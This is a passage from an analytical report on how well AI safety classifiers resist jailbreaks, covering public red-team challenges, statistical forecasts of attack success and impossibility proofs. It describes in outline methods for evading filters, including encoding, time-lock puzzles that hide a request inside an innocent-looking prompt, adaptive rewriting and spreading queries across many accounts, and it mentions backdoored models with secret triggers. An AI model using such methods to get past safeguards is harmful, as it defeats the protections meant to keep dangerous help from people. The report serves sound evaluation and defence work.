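With 10,000 attacks, the 4.4 percent figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points in either direction, so it is a precise estimate of how often the attacks in Anthropic's collection succeed. A different test covered people who could study the system and change their approach.

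### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. By the company's count, 339 participants passed at least the first question, and they spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that.

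Only one of the four had what Anthropic considered a fully universal jailbreak. Another's was borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the attack considerably for some of the other questions. The other two got answers to all eight questions with attacks that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

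The success rate is 4 in 339 among participants who passed the first question, and 4 in 13,960 among everyone who tried the system. Neither rate matters much once people can share a universal jailbreak.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows that the successful participants relied heavily on this feedback. They needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question, and even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the eighth. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them or investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

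In other ways, the test may have made the classifiers used in Anthropic's products look more robust than they are. The company says its deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, so they might be less robust. The jailbroken answers usually contained less detail than those of an unguarded model, but this is weak evidence that the loss of detail would persist, because participants tended to move on as soon as an answer passed.

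### The redesign of January 2026

In later tests, Anthropic found attacks that hid harmful content from classifiers that examined only one side of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, then a two-stage version that used less compute, and finally the production design, which uses a probe as its first stage. Paid participants attacked each system. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

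| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production design | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

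The production design uses far less compute, and it refuses fewer harmless requests than the separate classifiers did. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker than the rates suggest, because they are based on so few successful attacks. If the production design were exactly as weak as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. If it were no more robust than the two-stage version, a result this good would occur about half the time.

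Conditions also changed between the tests. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. The systems also did not all protect the same Claude model. Some of these changes probably helped the attackers, so the production design may be better than the comparison suggests.

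Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the production design without finding an attack that answered all eight questions at the required level. They learned from earlier failures, and one good idea could make all the following attempts more likely to succeed. Because the attempts were not random draws from a fixed source, the rule of three can't be used to conclude that fewer than one attempt in 66,000 would produce a universal jailbreak.

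Whether testing found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version depended on who was searching. Nobody in the paid programme found one in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, is therefore appropriately cautious in saying that nobody had "yet" discovered a universal jailbreak for the production design.

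### An automated search that cost $330

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated search had found a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries costing about $330. The institute did not say in its announcement which version of the classifiers was attacked, so the result cannot be compared directly with the January figures.

The $330 covers only running the search. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated blocks would probably get an ordinary account closed. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. The institute also defeated OpenAI's input classifier, and both companies developed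 specific countermeasures before the institute published its results.

These caveats make the attack less of an immediate threat, but the earlier evidence of robustness is still weaker than it seemed. Thousands of hours of human effort had produced one fully universal jailbreak, and a different kind of search then found another. The program also has to be developed only once. Anyone who obtains a working version can run it again for a few hundred dollars, unless the company has found a way to block the attack.

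### Hours of expert work

Because a query count leaves out the work of inventing an attack, AISI often reports how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. In the comparison behind its fortyfold increase for biological misuse, the experts needed ten minutes for the earlier system because they could exploit a publicly known weakness. For the later system, they needed over seven hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

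The time needed to jailbreak the same model varies greatly between subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI attributes most such differences to how much effort companies put into their defences. It found almost no relationship between general ability and resistance to attack across the models in one public competition.

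Later tests for cyber misuse also found jailbreaks within hours rather than weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as cited by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

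*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) nevertheless lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that withstood attack. The results are compatible because AISI's experts could develop new attacks, and did so against versions that OpenAI had not finished repairing. Either result alone would give a misleading impression of the model.

Expert hours are also a noisy measure, since each figure may come from one team finding one attack. If the time to a first success varied like the wait for a random event and averaged seven hours, a quarter of attempts would succeed within about two hours and another quarter would take about ten hours or more, so a difference between six and seven hours would not be meaningful. Under the same assumption, two equally strong systems would differ by at least fortyfold only about one time in 20, so AISI's comparison probably reflects a real improvement.

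Averages that include only successful attackers can also mislead. The four people who passed all eight questions in Anthropic's challenge each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50, or about 200 hours together. Participants spent the other 3,500 hours or so without passing all eight. Dividing the total by four gives 925 hours per success. The 50-hour average is a better guide to the danger from a highly skilled attacker, while the 925-hour figure better indicates how much time a large, mixed group would need per success.

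### Limiting queries and feedback

Companies can slow a search without improving the classifier. If an account may send 1,000 queries a day, a search of 660,000 queries takes 660 days from one account, or one day from 660 accounts. Closing accounts after repeated blocks has a stronger effect. If half of those queries were blocked and the company closed each account after 20 blocks, the attacker would need 16,500 accounts.

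Daily limits are less effective against skilled people, who need fewer queries than a program. Participants in the public challenge held about 80 conversations per hour, so 50 hours of work would come to about 4,000 conversations. A limit of 1,000 a day would hardly have slowed them. Bans after repeated blocks would have hindered them more.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because an attacker's search may stand out even if no single query does. This requires the company to store and compare more of its customers' traffic. Honest customers can also produce long runs of similar queries, for example when they test their own software, so the company needs to distinguish them from attackers or approve them in advance.

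Limiting feedback makes each query less informative to the attacker. A company can hide its classifiers' scores and make all refusals look alike, but it cannot hide whether the attacker got an answer. It can sometimes keep the attacker from learning whether the answer is any good. A real attacker would not have the grader that Anthropic's challenge provided, and would need time, skill and materials to check a dangerous laboratory procedure. In cybersecurity, the company has less control over the feedback because the attacker can often run the code and see whether it works.

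These limits don't remove any successful input from the search space. They don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on private computers, and they hardly affect someone who copies a finished jailbreak and needs only one query. A company that tests its system under the same limits as the public may therefore miss weaknesses that others could find. Testers with detailed feedback and accounts exempt from the limits can search further, and a second test with ordinary accounts can measure how much the limits would slow an attacker.

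## Estimating risk from a limited number of attempts

A company testing a guarded system may be able to make only a hundred attempts at each forbidden request, while attackers can make thousands. Evaluators therefore try to predict the results of many more attempts from the ones they have made. Some of their methods are quite accurate in the laboratory, but only for attackers who keep doing what the testers did.

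### Success within N attempts

The figure to predict is the attack success rate within N attempts. If θ is the chance that one try succeeds on a particular request, and the tries are independent, then

success within N = average over all requests of [1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ]

For N = 1, the expected success rate is the average of θ, the chance that a request succeeds on a single try. Very different sets of requests can have the same average. Suppose two quiz assistants each have a single-try rate of 10 percent. The first always gives away the answer to one question in ten and never gives away the rest, while the second has an independent 10 percent chance of giving away any answer on each try. After 20 tries at every question, the success rate is still 10 percent for the first assistant but about 88 percent for the second.

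Attacks can even change places as the number of tries grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that appends machine-written text to the request did better on a single try. One that randomly garbles letters overtook it by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries it had broken 93 percent of the requests against 75 percent. (A request is broken once any try has succeeded on it.)

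### The Beta model

To predict such curves, Feng and colleagues treat each request's chance θ as a draw from a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β:

density at θ = θᵅ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average chance is α / (α + β), and a small α means many requests have chances very close to zero.

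A request with chance θ survives N tries with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Multiplying this by the density only raises the power of (1 − θ) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the average over all requests is a ratio of two such constants:

share unbroken after N tries = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

= [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N⁻ᵅ. Writing C for the first bracket, which doesn't depend on N, gives

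share unbroken after N tries ≈ C × N⁻ᵅ

This result also makes intuitive sense. The requests that still fail after N tries are mostly those with a chance of success per try below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a chance below a small value x is roughly proportional to xᵅ, so the share still failing after N tries is roughly proportional to (1/N)ᵅ.

Setting the unbroken share to 1 − τ and solving for N gives the number of tries per request that an attacker needs to reach a target success rate τ:

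N ≈ [C / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

If the tester has already measured the success rate within n tries, a second version starts from that measurement and needs only α from the fitted curve:

N ≈ n × [(1 − success within n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Under Feng and colleagues' formulas, a small α makes the unbroken share shrink slowly and the required budget large, which contradicts their remark that a small α makes risk grow quickly.

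### Two systems with a single-try rate of 1 percent

If every request has exactly a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each independent try, about 95 percent of requests succeed within 299 tries. If the chances instead vary across requests according to a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, the average is still 0.1 / 10, or 1 percent, but far fewer requests succeed. C is about 1.25 and 299^−0.1 is about 0.57, so multiplying them shows that about 71 percent of requests remain unbroken after 299 tries and about 29 percent succeed.

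Sorting 1,000 requests by their chances shows where the difference comes from:

| Chance per try | Requests | Broken within 299 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 176 | 175 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 165 | 102 |
| Below 0.1% | 659 | 17 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **294** |

The 176 easiest requests produce about 93 percent of all first-try successes, so they largely determine the single-try rate, and nearly all of them are broken by the end. The 659 hardest requests have little effect on that rate but make up most of those still unbroken at the end. Half of all requests have a chance of success below about 1 in 16,000 per try, and by the budget formula, a 95 percent success rate would take nearly 100 trillion tries per request.

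The flatter curve should give a company only limited comfort. An attacker who would accept any of the answers that are easiest to get will get one quickly under Beta(0.1, 9.9), and the overall percentage doesn't show which requests produce them.

### How accurate the Beta forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested the model on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 tries per request to establish the true curves, then predicted success within 1,000 tries from samples of only 100. Across the twelve combinations, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it assumes that any request that failed in all 100 tries will never succeed.

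The researchers also used 200 tries per request to predict how many tries an attacker would need to break 95 percent of the requests. For the letter-garbling attack on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they predicted 466 and the true number was 484. In the other two cases they report, they predicted 382 when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

These are short extrapolations. The longest reaches less than two and a half times the number of tries already made, and a prediction of 197 tries, made from 200, isn't an extrapolation. In all three cases α was also fairly large, between 0.64 and 0.81. When α is small, the exponent 1/α magnifies any error in α. Raising α from 0.10 to 0.12 in the invented example would cut the estimate from nearly 100 trillion tries to less than 1 trillion.

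The Beta distribution is an assumption, chosen partly because it makes the mathematics easy. It passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the three failures to borderline results or to unusually many requests that almost always or almost never break. The fit also depends on the harm judge. For the letter-garbling attack on Llama, α was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with another.

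A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of breaking, so the model predicts that all of them break eventually. But a guarded system may have a filter that stops some requests every time. Feng and colleagues extend the formula to cover this case. If a share π of the requests is unbreakable, the success rate levels off at 1 − π. But a few hundred failures on one request cannot show whether its chance of breaking is zero or one in a million, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

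### Power laws and their bends

Researchers had observed this kind of curve before they had a model for it. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, attacked models repeatedly with random variations of the same request and fitted the formula

−ln(success within N) = a × N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants for each model and type of input. They used it to forecast the attack's performance with a tenth of the samples. When the success rate is close to 1, the left-hand side is almost equal to the unbroken share, so the formula matches the Beta model with b = α. The fit was good for many models, but the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly away from it, in the attacker's favour.

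Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why a power law appears in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For any single request, the probability that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. The average over requests shrinks slowly because a few requests have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of these per-attempt chances also follows one near zero. This explains an exception in the 2024 data. The attack broke every request on Llama 3 8B within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the curve, and success rose faster than any power law.

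*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law is only approximate. In its model, requests' chances of success follow a roughly log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent increases with more tries. The model predicted results for 10,000 variations per prompt after being fitted on up to 100. The experiments targeted open language models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most added noise directly to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, which an outsider cannot do to a commercial service.

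If Biroli is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will be too low when it extrapolates far. The other studies provide some support for this. GPT-4o's curve bent in that direction, and Feng and colleagues note that their remaining errors are more often underestimates than overestimates.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

The Beta model covers repeated tries at the same requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how dangerous the worst of a large number of different prompts will be. For example, a developer who has tried 1,000 prompts that all failed might want to know how dangerous the worst of 100,000 would be.

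Jones and colleagues estimate each prompt's chance p of producing a harmful answer, which is seldom exactly zero, and convert it into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, suggests that the highest score among n prompts should rise roughly linearly with ln n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a chance of 0.01 percent and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 0.1 percent, the line gives about 0.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 and 2 percent for the worst of 100,000.

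To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, using two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

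Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that signalled harmful content. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst prompt's chance of producing the keyword would exceed one half.

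### Repeated attempts in system cards

Some developers now publish success rates for more than one attempt. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports prompt injection tests after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran the tests in 19 scenarios, using attacks that had already worked on several models. After one attempt, the attack success rate was 0.1 percent for Mythos 5, the earlier Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. After 100 attempts, it was 4.8 percent for Mythos 5, 6.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 9.6 percent for Opus 4.8.

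Rounding alone could hide a difference of this size. A reported success rate of 0.1 percent per attempt can mean anything from 0.05 to 0.15 percent. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would range from 5 to 14 percent. Anyone comparing the three models on a single attempt would have called them equally robust.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often attacks succeeded against an older model: 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. If all targets were equally weak, the last two rates would be 38 and 99 percent. If success rates instead varied across targets according to a Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 20.3, the first two rates would match to within a percentage point, but the rate after 100 attempts would be 83 percent. The real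 curve flattened sooner, perhaps because some targets hardly ever break. A tester who had stopped at ten attempts would have had little reason to expect the lower figure.

Anthropic's cards also distinguish the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, without additional safeguards. With extended thinking, 0.54 percent of attempts succeeded, about 15 in all, and every success came in the same scenario. If all the scenarios had shared that success rate, about nine of them would be expected to have at least one success. Fixing a single weak scenario may require quite different measures from fixing a small weakness in all of them.

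Figures showing how attack success rises with repeated attempts are still uncommon. When VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in spring 2026, only Anthropic's included them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

### When the method of attack changes

All these forecasts assume that the method of attack stays fixed. The Beta model assumes that later tries are as likely to succeed as earlier ones, and the extreme-value method that later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and add that real attackers may adjust their prompts in response to the model. Biroli also excludes attacks that improve from one try to the next.

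Data from Feng and colleagues show that a forecast based on one attack can be far off if the attacker changes method. The attack that appends text succeeded on 75 percent of the requests on GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 tries, with a fitted α of 0.16. With that α, the budget formula predicts that a 95 percent success rate would take roughly 20 million tries per request. Another attack, which uses a model trained to rewrite requests with known jailbreak strategies, succeeded on 93 percent of the same requests within 50 tries, according to the same judge. The company could not have predicted that result from even a perfect forecast for the text-appending attack.

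Making more attempts with a fixed method doesn't show how vulnerable a model is to attacks that adapt. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts against each of several leading models using fixed disguises such as ciphers and role play, and at most 0.2 percent succeeded. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a language model rewrote its prompt after each refusal. These attacks usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, so they needed little extra budget.

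*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, measures how much attackers gain by adjusting their attempts. Each of its 21 scenarios gives the defending model a task, such as recommending whether to accept a scientific paper, and lets the attacker write part of the material. The attacker is a language model that has up to 15 rounds and can see its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defending model starts each round with no memory of the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

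| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so the figures for 15 rounds are not an upper limit either. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives an earlier range of 8.3 to 19.0 percent.

The increase alone does not prove that the attackers learned anything. A constant 0.55 percent chance of success per round would also produce a 7.9 percent success rate within 15 rounds, and would leave all 315 first rounds without a success about one time in six. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence of learning. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none of 36. Two of the 13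 wins are debatable, but excluding them hardly changes the comparison.

A tester who had run only the attackers without a memory would have seen all 540 attempts fail. The 95 percent confidence interval for those attackers' success rate has an upper limit of 9.6 percent of contests, but the same language models won 36 percent of contests when they could see their own notes.

Replacing the attacking model also changed the results. In the main test, Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. A company that bases its forecast on one attacking model may therefore need a new forecast when a better model comes out, even if its own system has not changed.

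Changes to the defence can also make a forecast wrong, and the real risk is sometimes lower than predicted. When Jain and colleagues gave the defending model a memory of earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57 to 31 percent. It fell to 15 percent when they also rewrote the attacker's instructions for a defender with a memory. A forecast from tests in which every attempt starts a new session could therefore overestimate the risk for a product that keeps track of the conversation, unless attackers can start a new one.

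## What the impossibility proofs show

Tests and forecasts cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried, so they cannot show whether a perfect defence is possible. Several researchers have tried to prove that it is impossible. Such a proof would cover future attacks as well as known ones, but only for systems that meet its assumptions.

### Gödel's theorem and the length of programs

Vassilev is a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof, Vassilev says that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

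Vassilev's argument starts with a policy and Γ, the set of prompts the policy blocks. The first step is to show that Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would contain a longest prompt. An attacker could put a harmless sentence in front of that prompt and tell the system to ignore the sentence. The result would be a longer adversarial prompt, which contradicts the assumption.

This step treats "harmful" and "blocked" as the same thing. The longer prompt is still harmful, but a guardrail might fail to block it, and then there is no contradiction. If prompts can be any length, there are plausibly infinitely many harmful ones. That alone doesn't rule out a finite guardrail, because a single rule against the word "quiz" blocks infinitely many prompts.

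The main step adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Gödel had shown in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Chaitin's version concerns the shortest program that outputs a given text. A very short program can output the same letter a million times, but a million random letters usually need a program about as long as the text itself. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, let T be the statement

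T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

The proof then has four steps:

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Γ is infinite, so T is true for some of its prompts.
2. Imagine a program that searches through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, in order of length. If it finds a valid proof of T for some prompt, it outputs that prompt and stops.
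3. This program is short, because its instructions have a fixed length and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part takes 5,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the whole program takes about 5,020 bits.
4. If the program ever stopped, 5,020 bits would have been enough to output a prompt that supposedly needs more than 1,000,000. That is impossible, so the search never finds a proof, even though T is true for some prompts.

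This works as an argument about the lengths of programs. Vassilev concludes from it that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it and jailbreak the system.

### An unprovable statement is not a jailbreak

That conclusion does not follow, because a guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about its shortest program. Vassilev introduces the idea of checking statements by proof with the example "x is an adversarial prompt" that the policy considers unacceptable. The statement in the proof itself is about program length, and no step connects the two. Suppose a visitor sends the museum's assistant the word "quiz" followed by a million random letters. Perhaps nobody can prove that this message has no short program, but a filter for the word "quiz" will still block it.

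The proof even assumes that blocking works. Γ contains only prompts that the policy blocks, so the policy has blocked every prompt for which T is true but unprovable. The program in the second step must also be able to list the members of Γ. If the policy's own guardrail provides the list, the proof relies on a guardrail that works.

A system that refuses every request is a counterexample to the theorem as Vassilev states it. Its only guardrail is a one-line rule that blocks infinitely many prompts. Chaitin's argument also applies to those prompts, so T is true but unprovable for some of them, yet no prompt can jailbreak the system.

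Vassilev defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking the others, so a system that refuses everything is not aligned. But the proof never uses the requirement to process acceptable prompts, and a valid proof would have to. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows how to state that requirement precisely. It calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output, "permissive" if it passes every permitted one, and "exact" if it does both. A guard that blocks everything is sound but not permissive.

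Requiring the guard to be exact would not be enough to repair the theorem. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a text is forbidden. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, so it has an exact guard. An impossibility proof therefore needs both a usefulness condition and a reason why the policy is hard to apply.

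Exactness is also more than many companies need. A museum might be content with an assistant that recognises 50 questions about opening hours and tickets, gives a prepared answer to each, and refuses everything else. This system is useful, and nobody can jailbreak it. A theorem about general-purpose assistants would have to specify how many requests the system must accept and how varied they must be.

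Amer and colleagues do not mention Vassilev's proof in their review of related proofs, and there appears to be no published critique of it.

### The version for real context windows

Real models limit prompt length, which makes Γ finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this situation and divides the proof into two cases. In one, programs of at most n bits can output every prompt in Γ. T is then false for every prompt, so nobody can prove it. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem asserts that some true statement has no proof, and T is false here.

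In the other case, at least one prompt has no program of n bits or fewer, and the earlier argument applies again. The argument needs n to be larger than the length of the searching program but smaller than the length of some prompt's shortest program, and there may be no such number. A prompt of a million tokens, at four characters per token and eight bits per character, is about 32 million bits. A program can always output a prompt by quoting it, so no prompt needs a program much longer than that. But if the policy is a classifier with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each, a searching program that contains it takes at least 64 billion bits, and T is false for every prompt when n is that large. A policy with a much shorter description would avoid this problem, but the argument would still produce only an unprovable statement about a prompt's shortest program.

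If the number of prompts is finite, an exact guard exists in principle, because a table could list every prompt with its correct verdict. Amer and colleagues make the same point about outputs of limited length. Such a table would be too large to build for a million-token window, but Vassilev's theorem does not deal with limits on computing resources.

Vassilev uses the theorem to argue that companies should search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, to make new attacks cost more than attackers can spend. This advice is sensible, but the experiments in which adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences support it much better than the proof does. Vassilev's informal argument about ambiguity is also more convincing than the proof. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, an academic cryptographer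 or a criminal, and the text alone may not show which.

### A message that a fast filter cannot open

A second proof, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), excludes filters that refuse everything by requiring a filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability. It shows that, if time-lock puzzles exist, some models will follow harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

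A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a certain amount of computation. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares it to a box that nobody can open before a set time. In the best-known design, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers p and q to get n, and picks a starting number r. The key to the message is the result of squaring r again and again, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

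key = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers does not speed up the work. The sender has a shortcut, however, because anyone who knows p and q can replace the enormous exponent with a small one:

e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

key = rᵉ mod n

For example, with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, n is 77. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender calculates that 1,024 mod 60 is 4, and gets the same key from 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes far too large for anyone to recover from n. Cryptographers believe there is no other shortcut, but they have not proved it, so the theorem has to assume that such puzzles exist.

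Ball and colleagues use the puzzle as follows:

1. The attacker locks a forbidden request with the key. The locked request and the puzzle together look like a string of random digits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally uses random digits to choose among possible next words. The attacker gives it the locked string instead, and it writes what looks like an ordinary innocent prompt.
3. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle. Without the key, it cannot distinguish this prompt from one written with truly random digits.
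4. The model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. If it finds no hidden request, it answers the visible prompt as usual.

The theorem applies only if the innocent prompts are varied enough to leave room for the hidden string. It therefore does not apply to the museum assistant, which permits only 50 questions.

### A model built to be unsafe

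Ordinary models do not perform the fourth step. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does, and concede that it may show "contrived behavior". The theorem is that for every ordinary model, there is a modified model and a matching attacker that together defeat the filter. Marinov and Fitzgerald explain in *Lecture 18* (2026), their notes on a lecture by Gluch, that this does not imply that every deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's headline therefore overstates the theorem.

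The construction matters most to someone who must filter a model they cannot inspect, such as an outside auditor. The auditor wants a filter that works whatever the model does internally, and a single counterexample shows that no fast filter can guarantee this. A company that trained its own model and has good reason to think the model does not search prompts for hidden puzzles is in a better position, but it still has no guarantee against other attacks.

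Ball and colleagues argue that weaknesses that seem artificial can turn out to be real. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the 2026 version of their paper, adds experiments with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 2, let through 34 percent of them in plain text and 66 to 88 percent after simple encoding. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79 percent in plain text and 78 to 92 percent after encoding.

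These results are good evidence that small filters miss requests that larger models may be able to decode, but weak evidence for the theorem itself. Developers could train a filter to recognise simple encodings, whereas the theorem concerns puzzles that a fast filter can't solve however much it is trained. Quanta Magazine describes a related attack on several commercial chatbots that used a simple letter-substitution code. The attack's lead author, Jaiden Fairoze, says the team "didn't really use any actual cryptography".

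### How large the gap in computing power must be

The theorem applies only if the filter is much faster than the model. If the model can take t steps, the filter must take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the puzzle. For example, if t is a trillion and ε is one half, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than a million steps. It would not cover a filter that takes 1 percent of the model's steps, which is 10 billion.

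Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. But the theorem concerns the number of steps that must happen one after another, and a smaller model does less work in total without necessarily taking proportionally fewer steps in sequence. Comparing parameters therefore does not show whether the gap is large enough.

The main theorem does not apply to a filter as strong as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald give two reasons why such a filter may not help. The company could use a trustworthy filter in place of the model, and an untrustworthy one would leave the company with the same problem it has with the model. The second reason is better, but it overlooks that a filter that can only answer "allow" or "block" cannot itself give an attacker dangerous instructions. A company might therefore reasonably trust a model as a filter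 before trusting it as an assistant. An attacker might still find prompts that fool a strong filter, which Marinov and Fitzgerald do not rule out.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover stronger filters, including some more powerful than the model. These versions assume that the attacker and the model share a secret key, or that the model has a public key that the attacker can use to hide requests. This might worry a company that suspects someone has planted a secret trigger in its model. For an honestly trained model, the assumption is even less realistic than assuming a built-in puzzle solver.

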